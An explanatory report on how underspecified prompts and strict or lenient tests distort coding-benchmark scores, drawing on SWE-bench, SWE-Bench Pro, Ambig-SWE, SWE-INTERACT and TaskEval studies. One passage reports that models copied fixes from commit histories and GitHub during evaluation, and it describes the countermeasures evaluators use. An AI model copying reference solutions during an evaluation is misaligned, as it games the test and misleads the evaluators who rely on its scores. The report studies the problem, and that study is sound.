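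Sometimes the existing code in a repository suggests the wrong answer. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) discusses a task from the web framework Django in which a form for choosing dates crashes if someone submits a very large year. The issue's stated requirement is to stop the crash, but it doesn't specify what the form should return. For other invalid dates, the existing code returns the values that the user submitted. An agent that follows this convention stops the crash but still fails, because the test requires the text `0-0-0`.

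### Correct changes that fail

Aggarwal and Hu tried to automatically find tasks whose tests enforce requirements missing from the prompt. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's prompt and tests, but not the repository or the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct change would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered that some would fail. On a separate set of labelled tasks, this method flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those considered fair. Its accuracy is less certain for borderline tasks, which this set excluded.

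It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 30 highest-scoring submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also checked whether the tests had rejected good work.

They collected 2,186 failed code changes for flagged tasks from those submissions. Each had failed tests for the new behaviour without breaking anything that already worked. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests wherever it judged that they required something the prompt didn't specify. The looser tests still had to reject the unfixed code, accept the gold patch and accept changes that had passed before. Of the 2,186 changes, 61% passed the loosened tests.

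Loosening any test lets more programs through, including wrong ones. To measure this effect, the researchers had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the changes that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. Most of these changes came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the changes the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

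Some of the 61% are probably wrong for the same reason. If all of them were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks (6.6 to 12 percentage points), and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. Even so, the large gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that strict tests reject many correct changes.

### Remembered fixes

A model trained on the original fix may be able to supply a detail that the prompt omits. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model implemented it.

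GPT-5.2 received the same prompt as any other model but had more information about what the tests would check. That information could have come from Django's public release notes, which describe the change and which GPT-5.2 appeared to have retained from training. Removing copies of SWE-bench from the training data would not remove this kind of information.

Memorization can help on any task, but it distorts comparisons most when the prompt omits something essential. A capable model that has never seen the fix can still solve a fair task, but on django-14725 it would have to guess the parameter's name. Once the leading models solve nearly all the fair tasks, the differences between their scores depend increasingly on the unfair ones, and a higher score may mean only that a model has memorized more fixes.

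OpenAI also tested directly for memorised fixes by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced a new rule for valid usernames when given only the task's identifier. This shows that the models had memorised some fixes, but it doesn't show how often memorisation changed a result.

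In its report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how much memorisation affected scores. A Claude-based checker compared the models' changes with the gold patches and looked for signs of copying, such as identical comments. Before any tasks were removed, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Removing the suspicious tasks, 8% to 15% of each benchmark, reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, although it found signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

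This check is better at finding copied code than at finding a single remembered fact. A model could recall the name `edit_only`, write the rest of the change itself and produce code that looks quite different from the gold patch. The 3.5-point figure may therefore understate how much models gain from remembering requirements the prompt leaves out.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken

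According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No model could score more than 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. The 80.3% figure matches the five-trial average Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Mythos 5's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. It failed about 22 of the 500 tasks, so it passed roughly 60 or more of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty.

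Lenient tests explain some of the passes on broken tasks, because a task with a low-coverage test counts as broken but is easier to pass. The agent-assisted review put about 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (4.1%) in this category, and the engineers put about 69 (9.4%) there. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of these, at least 26 passes on broken tasks would remain unexplained under the agent-assisted count, and at least 36 under the engineers' count.

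Lenient tests may be more common than either review found. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined 242 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.8 solved 61.2% according to the hidden tests. An audit then searched for cases where the model's programs violated a formal specification, a mathematical statement of the correct behaviour. Only 17.4% passed the audit. A formal specification can be stricter than the prompt, so some of the rejected programs may have met every requirement in the prompt.

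Memory could also explain other passes, as with `edit_only`. Agents can also look up the fix during the evaluation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record all past changes to the code. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub, and about a third of the affected solutions failed once the researchers blocked access. To guard against this, Epoch AI deletes the later history and disables network access in its SWE-bench Verified runs. None of this shows how much copying contributed to the 80.3%.

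A model may also make the choice the tests expect without having seen the fix. Aggarwal and Hu checked their method on tasks that were supposed to be fair, but four of these were flagged because their tests required an arbitrary choice, such as a particular order or an exact error message. Nearly all the leading submissions still passed those four. Luck probably isn't the only reason, since models learn from code written by people and may pick up the same habits.

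Finally, some of the tasks may not be broken. OpenAI's two reviews must have disagreed about at least 49 of them, and reviewers can differ over what an agent should be able to infer. When engineers working with Dan and colleagues examined 200 flagged tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, they rejected the reported faults in 45. However, 26 of those reports claimed that the prompt revealed the solution, which would make a task easier.

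The best way to check whether a missing requirement caused a failure is to add it and run the task again. Dan and colleagues did this for a task that lists the applications installed on a Mac, which no system had solved. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected `Sample`, but agents returned `Sample.app` or an error message. After the prompt was revised to say that agents should remove the `.app` ending and leave unreadable fields empty, all five systems passed. Every system had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

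## Supplying missing information through written requirements or clarifying questions

Dan and colleagues added missing requirements to tasks that models had already failed. An evaluator can also complete the prompts before testing any model, or leave them incomplete and let the model ask clarifying questions. Completing the prompts gives every model the same information. Letting models ask questions is closer to how developers work, but the information each model gets depends on its questions and on who answers them.

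### SWE-Bench Pro's requirements and interfaces

Deng and colleagues filled in missing information in the prompts before releasing SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Some of the code changes they started from had almost no explanation; one had only the message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import" and an issue number. Human writers turned it into a bug report describing an app's failure to import contact files in version 4.0 of the vCard format, how to reproduce it and what the app should do instead.

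The requirements that the writers added to each prompt can be very exact. For example, if a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements include that message. When a solution has to create or change functions or classes that other code uses, a separate interface section of the prompt gives their names, files, inputs and outputs.

The published example comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. The agent must add Google Books as a source of book data for cases where Amazon has none. The problem statement explains why incomplete records are a problem and what the new source should provide. The requirements and interface add details such as these:

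- The program may turn to Google Books only if the request sets both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true`.
- If Google Books returns several results for one book number, the program must log a warning and skip the book.
- A function named `stage_from_google_books`, in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`, must save the data using `Batch.add_items`.
- A general class called `BaseLookupWorker` handles background lookups, and `AmazonLookupWorker` extends it.

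Deng and colleagues intended the problem statement to be enough to solve a task, but this one doesn't mention the two settings. An agent that followed it could query Google Books after every failed Amazon lookup and then fail a test of the settings. Describing the settings therefore completes the specification. The function names are necessary if the tests call them, but they also suggest how to divide up the work. `Batch.add_items` and the two classes come closer to describing a particular solution. Deng and colleagues say that the requirements never leak solutions. The example contains no code to copy, but it identifies which files to edit and several of the parts to add.

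### Why scores fall without the additions

Deng and colleagues ran two models with and without the additions, limiting each attempt to 50 turns and $2. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the tasks with the full prompt and 8.4% with the problem statement alone, a difference of about 128 of the 731 public tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to correct programs that fail the tests. They argue that without the additions, agents write a wider variety of solutions, while the tests still accept only a narrow set. This must explain some of the drop, because an agent that had to invent its own name for `stage_from_google_books` would fail any test that called the function. Agents failed the Pylint task in the same way, because they couldn't guess the name `get_annotation`.

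But a test can reject only a program that an agent submits. Even with the full prompt, GPT-5 ended 394 of its 541 unresolved runs (72.8%) without submitting anything. A judge model attributed nearly all of these to errors in using tools, but the cost cap probably also contributed. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the tasks in the main results, which list the same 50-turn limit but no cost cap. An agent that doesn't know which files to edit must spend more of a small budget searching, so removing the additions may have increased the number of unfinished runs. The published comparison gives only resolution rates, which don't show whether this happened.

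Location hints can help even when they don't include anything about what a test expects. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asks agents to find and fix bugs without the original bug reports. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of them, compared with 19.2% when the prompt listed the files and lines that the reference fixes changed, and 75.3% with information from the bug reports. Locations probably matter less in SWE-Bench Pro, where the problem statement already describes what is wrong, but they could still account for part of GPT-5's 17.5-point drop.

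An experiment could show how much each explanation contributes by varying the prompt and the grading separately. Some agents would receive only the problem statement and others the full prompt. Evaluators would grade every program twice, once with the original tests and once with tests that accept any names and any behaviour the problem statement allows. If the original tests were rejecting correct programs, most of the gap between the two groups should disappear under the tolerant tests. Any remaining gap would mean that the additions had helped agents write a working program. A third group could receive the problem statement and a list of files to edit, to measure the value of location hints directly. Every group would need a budget large enough to finish most tasks.

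Tests can reject correct programs even when the prompt is complete. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, had GPT-6 Astra judge 150 code changes that GPT-5.6 Terra had written for 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The official tests rejected 26 (32.5%) of the 80 changes that the judge considered correct and accepted 28 of the 70 that it considered wrong. The judge may have made mistakes, but its results are consistent with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

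### Requirements that no test checks

An independent audit that drew on Claude's analysis examined 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that the requirements lists frequently specified far more than an agent needed to pass the tests. In a task from the email service Tutanota, for instance, the tests check the core functionality, but the requirements also specify implementation details that no test checks.

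An agent can ignore requirements that the tests don't check and still pass. An agent that follows them does more work and has more chances to break something, so it can score lower than one that ignores them. Untested details can also make a task easier if they describe the reference solution. Adding requirements therefore makes a task fairer only if they supply something that the tests check and the agent couldn't otherwise work out.

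Lu and colleagues check for untested requirements when they build their own benchmark. A model writes up to five faulty versions of the gold patch, each breaking one requirement in the prompt, and the tests must reject all of them. The first valid sets of tests missed 271 of 1,307 faulty versions (20.7%), so even tests written for a particular list of requirements often failed to cover it. Because each task has at most five faulty versions, some requirements in a long list may still go unchecked.

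### Rebuilding a request from the whole conversation

Lu and colleagues take their tasks from recorded sessions, mainly from the public SWE-chat data, in which developers add and change requirements as they work with coding agents. In 87.6% of the tasks, the final prompt relies on at least one message after the first, and about 14% of the tasks span several sessions.

The SessionFarmer system first groups the conversations and code changes that served a single goal into an "episode". A model then writes a prompt that lists the requirements still in force at the end of the episode. Each requirement must cite the messages that support it, and it must come from the developer's instructions or from a proposal by the agent that the developer approved. The model uses the final code only to check which of the requested behaviours the developer and agent completed. This should let fewer implementation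 hints into the prompt than working backwards from the tests and the gold patch would. SessionFarmer produced 242 public tasks. The best combination of model and agent software, Kimi K3 with Codex, succeeded in 39.3% of attempts on these tasks.

Lu and colleagues tested how much of the conversation the model needs to write a prompt that covers a task's requirements. They had it write prompts from the developer's first message, the whole first session or the full episode, then compared each prompt with a separate reference list of requirements. For 34 tasks that extended over several sessions, prompts written from the first message alone fully covered 26% of the list, compared with 54% for the first session and 75% for the full episode. For 20 tasks with one session, coverage rose from 49% with the first message to 78% with the whole session.

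The reference list came from the full episode and the gold patch, so a writer who saw only the first message was bound to miss some requirements, and the useful result is how many. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the requirements still missing at 75% coverage to strict grading of paraphrases and to requests that didn't concern the code. They measured coverage but didn't compare how well agents performed with the three kinds of prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how many tasks agents would fail because of the missing requirements.

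Later messages can also reverse earlier ones. When Lu and colleagues classified what later sessions contributed, about 28% of the labels were for changing or replacing an earlier requirement. An agent that faithfully followed the first message might build something the developer had since rejected, and its code would fail tests based on the final version.

### Letting the agent ask

An evaluator who rebuilds the prompt from the whole conversation works out what the user wants, whereas other benchmarks leave that to the model. An early one, *HumanEvalComm* (2024), changes HumanEval's descriptions by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and the right response is to ask a question before writing code. Ordinary HumanEval grading would count such a question as a failure because it isn't a program.

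Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, applied the idea to coding agents. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on SWE-bench Verified in three settings:

- **Full:** The agent receives the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, but cannot ask questions.
- **Hidden:** The agent receives only a summary by GPT-4o, which had instructions to leave out the details needed for a solution. It cannot ask questions.
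- **Interaction:** The agent receives the summary and must question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o. This user has the issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change. The agent may contact it up to three times.

One summary describes a method that fails when its input is a string of bytes, but doesn't name the method. Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the name, and the simulated user answered `Header.fromstring`. For another summary, Llama 3.1 70B asked about known workarounds, but the simulated user had no information to give.

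All six models resolved significantly more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, and more again in the Full setting. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of its Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages overstate what the questions recovered, because they include issues that the model could solve from the summary alone. For example, a model whose score fell by half without the details would be at 50% before asking anything. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder could also take up to 100 steps, while the other models could take up to 30.

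In the Interaction setting, the simulated user has information about the files and can give the model file locations that the issue may lack. The table shows how often each model obtained file locations and its resolution rates with and without them, all in percent.

| Model | Issues where it learned file locations | Resolved without locations | Resolved with locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
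| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6 | 55.4 | 52.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0 | 37.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7 | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives overall rates of 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, which contradict the figures in this table. The table also doesn't establish that the locations caused the higher rates, since the models chose when to ask and may have asked on different kinds of issues. Still, the two newest models' rates differed least in proportion to their rates without locations. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was about a tenth higher with locations and Qwen 3 Coder's was slightly lower, while the other four models' rates were higher by nearly half or more. The newest models may have been able to find the files themselves. Their questions were most useful when they were about behaviour that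 the models couldn't discover in the repository.

### Noticing that something is missing

The Interaction prompt tells the agent that the user is holding back details. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions optional and gave each agent either the full issue or the summary. A good agent would ask questions when given the summary and start work without asking when given the full issue.

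When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on about 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full issues. When the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, it asked questions on about 82% of the summaries but only 3% of the full issues. With the same encouragement, Llama asked questions on nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any prompt, so testing it in the Interaction setting required a compulsory question phase.

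Even the best of these results may overstate how well a model would notice a gap in a real request. The summaries were short and vague, and kept an average of only 8.5% of the names and other specific items in the issues. Genuinely underspecified issues more often included code, error messages and steps to reproduce the problem. One missing requirement in a detailed issue is harder to notice than a general lack of detail in a two-sentence summary.

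No model can learn by asking questions about a requirement that appears only in the hidden tests. The simulated user answers only from the issue and its discussion, so it can restore what the summary removed, but otherwise it replies that it doesn't have the information. An agent that asked what to call the helper function in the Pylint task would learn the name only if someone had mentioned it in the discussion. Before questions can repair an underspecified prompt, an evaluator has to find the missing requirement and give it to the simulated user.

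In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) kept the original requests for 163 Python and Java tasks and searched the repositories, discussions and merged changes for decisions that the requests left implicit. They found an average of 4.5 per task and wrote each one as a question with an answer. In one task, the program OpenRefine wrongly removes spaces at the ends of values when it imports tab-separated files. The request doesn't specify whether the fix should also affect comma-separated files, and the reference answer is that it must not.

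The agents in SWE-RPG can't ask these questions, but Zhou and colleagues use the answers to diagnose failures afterwards. Agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Depending on the configuration, between 24.5% and 46.0% of runs ended in failures that a judge model attributed to not understanding the requirements. This was the largest category of failure for most configurations. But the judge classified each failure by the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong, so a run with both a misunderstood requirement and a coding error counted as a requirements failure. Some of the reference answers may also reflect choices that no agent could have inferred. Rerunning the tasks with the answers provided would show how many of these failures the missing information caused.

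### Starting from a one-line idea

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, give the model much less to begin with. Their benchmark, ReqClarifyBench, has 341 tasks that involve building whole games, small apps or websites. The opening request averages 13 tokens, while the full requirements document behind it averages 2,380 tokens and contains 193 separate requirements. The model may question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds, then writes its own requirements document. A judge model compares this with the original and calculates

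ReqAlign = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

where N is the number of original requirements, and sᵢ is 1 if the new document covers requirement i, 0 if it omits it and −1 if it contradicts it.

The simulated user has one of three personalities, modelled on people in the SWE-chat data. An "expert nitpicker" gives precise answers, a "vague requester" leaves much unsaid, and a "mind changer" revises the requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.842 with the expert, 0.681 with the vague requester and 0.659 with the mind changer. The averages across all six models were 0.609, 0.433 and 0.439, in the same order. The user's personality therefore affected scores more than the choice between some models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, which had overall averages of 0.577 and 0.521.

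Chen, Zhong and colleagues then tested whether better documents led to better software. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs from the opening request alone, from a document it had written without asking any questions, and from documents it had written after questioning the user. The table gives the scores on the three benchmarks used for the tasks.

| What the model worked from | GameCraft-Bench | MiniAppBench | WebGen-Bench |
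|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.012 | 0.451 | 0.271 |
| Document without questions | 0.273 | 0.543 | 0.384 |
| Document after questions | 0.418 | 0.943 | 0.659 |

The middle row serves as a control because the model writes the document without asking questions, so the document contains no new information from the user. It still raised every score, and on GameCraft-Bench it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total improvement. Comparing only the first and last rows would credit the questions with gains that came from writing the document.

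The gains between the second and third rows are large, but a real user might not help as much. The original requirements documents drew on materials from the source benchmarks, which could include test cases and grading criteria, so the simulated user's answers may have revealed what the graders checked. GPT-5.6 Sol also played the user, which may have made the answers easier for it to interpret.

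### How the simulated user affects the score

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared complete prompts with conversations on the same tasks, using 25 from each of three benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, and keeping the original grading. In the conversations, a simulated user starts with a brief request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements a few at a time. The simulated user is instructed to act as an expert nitpicker, a persona again based on SWE-chat.

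For comparison, the researchers also tested a neutral user, who has the same requirements but explains them when the agent asks. In their example, the neutral user gives the whole specification in the first message, approves the plan with one correction and accepts the first version of the code. The nitpicking user is still correcting function names and settings several messages later. The table shows resolution rates in percent, with separate results for each of the two models that played the nitpicking user.

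| Agent's model | Complete prompt | Neutral user | Nitpicking user (Opus 4.7) | Nitpicking user (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

The two strongest models succeeded about half as often when they had to obtain the requirements through conversation. Missing information explains only part of this drop. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs. Programming errors and requirements the agent had heard but forgotten each made up about a third of the labels. About 12% were for requirements the simulated user never revealed, which the researchers consider the benchmark's fault. A conversation therefore tests whether an agent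 can keep track of changing instructions as well as discover them, so its score does not directly measure how well the agent asks questions.

The simulated user's behavior also affects scores. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user and 22.7% with the nitpicking one. When GPT-5.5 replaced Claude Opus 4.7 as the nitpicking user, with the same instructions, Opus 4.8's score rose to 30.7%. GPT-5.5 examined the agent's code four to five times as often as Opus 4.7 did and spread its requirements over more messages. The order of the leading models also changed. As the coding agent, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 with one simulator and behind it with the other, and the two were level with the neutral user.

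These differences involve few tasks. Each column comes from a single attempt at 75 tasks, of which Opus 4.8 solved 22 with the neutral user, 17 with the first nitpicking user and 23 with the second. When Raghavendra and colleagues combined the two nitpicking runs, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8 was 20.2% to 34.3%, which includes all three of its scores with simulated users. Four of the five models did worse with the Opus 4.7 nitpicker than with the neutral user, so nitpicking probably has some effect, but measuring that effect would take repeated runs with each simulator.

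## Rewriting every task to the same levels of information

The requirements that human writers added to SWE-Bench Pro depend on what each task's tests check, so the amount of added detail varies from task to task. For every task, TaskEval replaces the benchmark's single prompt with 18 new ones at the same three levels of detail, then averages a model's results over all of them. The aim is to measure the difficulty of the task itself, apart from any difficulty that one particular wording adds.

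Tambon and colleagues first released the study in July 2024 as *Assessing Programming Task Difficulty for Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* and published a revised version in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. All the models they tested are now old.

### How uneven benchmark prompts are

Tambon and colleagues wrote new prompts for their lowest level of detail instead of using each benchmark's own, because Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, had found that prompts within a benchmark are inconsistent. Siddiq and colleagues read 3,566 prompts from nine Python and Java benchmarks and found at least one quality problem in 82% of them. In their HumanEval sample, 88.6% of the prompts had an inconsistent style and 17.4% contained spelling or grammar mistakes.

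Most of these problems concern style, and only 1.5% of the HumanEval prompts had an unclear description. But the study also shows some differences in information. HumanEval's function names usually suggest what the function does, while the ODEX benchmark builds its names from ID numbers, and every function in the MathQA set is named `problem`. Some worked examples are also wrong. The docstring of HumanEval's `longest` shows an empty line where the correct output is `None`, Python's value for "nothing".

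Siddiq and colleagues corrected the problems in the Python and Java versions of HumanEval and ran five models on the old and new prompts. With every correction in place, GPT-3.5's pass@1 rose from 0.249 to 0.275 in Python and fell from 0.876 to 0.713 in Java. The other four models' Java scores also fell. Every model scored zero on the prompts where the researchers had replaced an uninformative function name, including six Java prompts that GPT-3.5 had previously solved 87.5% of the time. The tests most likely still called the functions by their old names, so the drops in Java probably don't mean that tidier prompts do harm.

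### The procedure

For each task, TaskEval follows these steps:

1. Remove any worked examples from the docstring.
2. Have GPT-4 write a prompt at each of three levels, building each level on the one before.
3. Have GPT-4 rephrase the prompts to produce six wordings per level, which makes 18 prompts.
4. Have each model write five programs for every prompt, 90 in all, and run them on the benchmark's tests. A program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
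5. Average the 90 results to get the model's score on the task.
6. Use the scores of all the models on all the tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability.

The table shows the three levels for HumanEval's `unique`, which has the one-line reference solution `return sorted(set(l))`.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Prompt for `unique`, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, the inputs and the outputs | Return a sorted list of the unique elements in a given list |
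| 2 | Also a plain-language description of how the reference solution works | Convert the list to a set to remove duplicates, convert it back to a list, and sort it |
| 3 | Also direct references to the solution's code | Apply `set(l)` to the input `l`, turn the result back into a list, and sort it with `sorted()` |

The level 1 prompt for `unique` specifies the correct output, and the other two add only implementation hints. At level 3, the model mostly has to translate the instructions into Python.

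Tambon and colleagues applied the procedure to the 164 tasks in HumanEval+ and to 200 methods from ClassEval, two from each class. For ClassEval, the model also saw the outline of the rest of the class, and only the docstring of the target method changed. Each of the five models generated 90 programs per task, for a total of 163,800. Two of the researchers checked the prompts by hand to make sure that each fitted its level and that rephrasing had not changed its meaning.

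### From scores to difficulty

A simple average gives a model the same credit for solving a task that every model solves as for solving one that no other model can solve. Item response theory (IRT) accounts for these differences between tasks. TaskEval treats tasks as the test items and models as the test takers.

Many versions of IRT assume that each answer is right or wrong. TaskEval's scores are fractions, such as 63 correct programs out of 90, so it uses a formula from Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, which they designed for scores between 0 and 1:

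expected score = 1 / (1 + (d/(1−d))^a × ((1−t)/t)^a)

Here t is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, both between 0 and 1. The exponent a is the discrimination, which sets how strongly the expected score depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the two fractions cancel and the expected score is 0.5.

Suppose a model has ability t = 0.7 and a task has difficulty d = 0.3 and discrimination a = 0.5. Both d/(1−d) and (1−t)/t equal 0.3/0.7, or about 0.429. Raising each to the power 0.5, which is the same as taking its square root, gives 0.655. Their product is 0.429, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.429), or 0.70, which means the model should write a correct program about 70% of the time.

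The next table keeps the difficulty at 0.3 and compares this model with a weaker one for three values of a.

| Discrimination | Expected score at ability 0.4 | Expected score at ability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The two models differ by 26 points when the discrimination is 2 and by 14 points when it is 0.5. When the discrimination is negative, the weaker model does better, and a low "difficulty" no longer means that a task is easy. The task in the last row has a low difficulty of 0.3, yet both models fail it more often than not.

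A program estimates these values by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the observed scores. Tambon and colleagues report a close fit, with an R² of about 0.93 for both benchmarks (R² is the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for). But the formula has two adjustable values for every task and only five scores per task to match, so a close fit is weak evidence that the values are accurate.

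The sign of the discrimination is especially hard to estimate, because an easy task with positive discrimination can produce the same score as a hard task with negative discrimination. In *β⁴-IRT*, Ferreira-Junior, Silva Filho and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 test takers and 1,000 items with known values. The original fitting method got the sign wrong for 109 items, while their improved method got every sign right. The improved method sets each item's starting discrimination from the correlation between test takers' average scores and their scores on that item, then keeps the sign fixed.

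Tambon and colleagues used the same kind of starting value with the original formula. But they computed each correlation from five models instead of 1,000 simulated test takers, so one model's unusually good or bad result on a task could reverse the correlation.

### Difficulty in the two benchmarks

GPT-3.5 had the highest estimated ability, with DeepSeek's coding model and MagiCoder close behind, followed by CodeGemma and CodeLlama. This order matches the models' rankings on the original benchmarks, but the new prompts changed how hard individual tasks were. The SQL task, for example, became hard without its example.

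For most of the models, ClassEval had more tasks than HumanEval+ with an expected score above 90% and more with one below 10%, while HumanEval+ had more in between. The median difficulty was low for both, at 0.19 for HumanEval+ and 0.15 for ClassEval. The tasks that best separated the models generally had difficulties between 0.2 and 0.4. On easier or harder tasks, the models tended to succeed or fail together.

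Removing the examples may have contributed to the difference between the benchmarks. Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand found that adding a test to the prompt helps much more on ClassEval than on HumanEval. If ClassEval's descriptions depend more on examples, then removing the examples takes necessary information away from more of its tasks, and some of its very hard tasks may be hard because that information is missing.

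The same doubt applies to results for groups of similar tasks. ClassEval's tasks about SQL queries had a mean difficulty of 0.44 and a low discrimination of 0.61, so strong and weak models struggled alike. Tambon and colleagues conclude that SQL remains a challenge for these models. But the same pattern would also appear if the tests require one exact wording of a query, as in the age-range task, and the prompt doesn't show that wording.

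### Comparison with developers' judgments

Tambon and colleagues also paid developers to judge 120 of the tasks. They had wanted the developers to write the programs, but several participants in a pilot study used language models despite a ban. In the main study, at least five developers per task read several prompts for it and estimated how long the task would take them. The researchers used the median estimate as the human difficulty rating.

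They compared these ratings with the IRT difficulties using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Near misses counted as partial agreement. Kappa was 0.21 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for ClassEval. Developers thought ClassEval was much harder than HumanEval+, estimating 20 minutes or more for 40% of its tasks, compared with 17% for HumanEval+.

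Some of the disagreement reflects a real difference in what people and models find difficult. In HumanEval's `fix_spaces`, the program must replace spaces with underscores, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a single dash. The median developer expected this to take five minutes, but the task's estimated difficulty for the models was 0.96. The models' programs usually mixed up the two rules and produced a dash followed by underscores. The prompt states both rules, so missing information doesn't explain these failures.

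In other cases, missing information could produce the same disagreement. A developer who estimates a time from the prompt never has to pass the hidden tests. If the tests require an exact format that only the deleted example showed, the developer may rate the task as easy while every model fails it. The low kappa values are good evidence that human estimates can't replace measurements on models, but they don't show that all the disagreement comes from differences in how humans and models program.

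### Negative discrimination as a warning sign

TaskEval's most useful result for the study of prompts came from tasks with negative discrimination, where weaker models did better than stronger ones. Tambon and colleagues examined the 12 such tasks with difficulties below 0.5, nine from ClassEval and three from HumanEval+. Most models fail these tasks, and the stronger ones fail more often, as in the last row of the table above. The researchers found that eight of the 12 tasks, including seven from ClassEval, had a fault in the original prompt that carried over into the rewritten prompts.

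One faulty task asks for a method that calculates the cosine of an angle in degrees. The class already has a method called `taylor`, which does the calculation with a standard approximation. The prompt shows that `taylor` exists but not its code, which converts the angle from degrees to radians. Most models sensibly converted the angle before calling `taylor`, so the program converted it twice. For an angle of 60 degrees, this gives about 0.9998 instead of 0.5. CodeLlama and CodeGemma, the two weakest models, left out the extra conversion more often, so they were right more often.

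A worked example would have helped only a little here. An example showing that the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5 doesn't show where the conversion takes place, although a model that could run its program would detect that something was wrong. The prompt needed one more sentence saying what input `taylor` expects.

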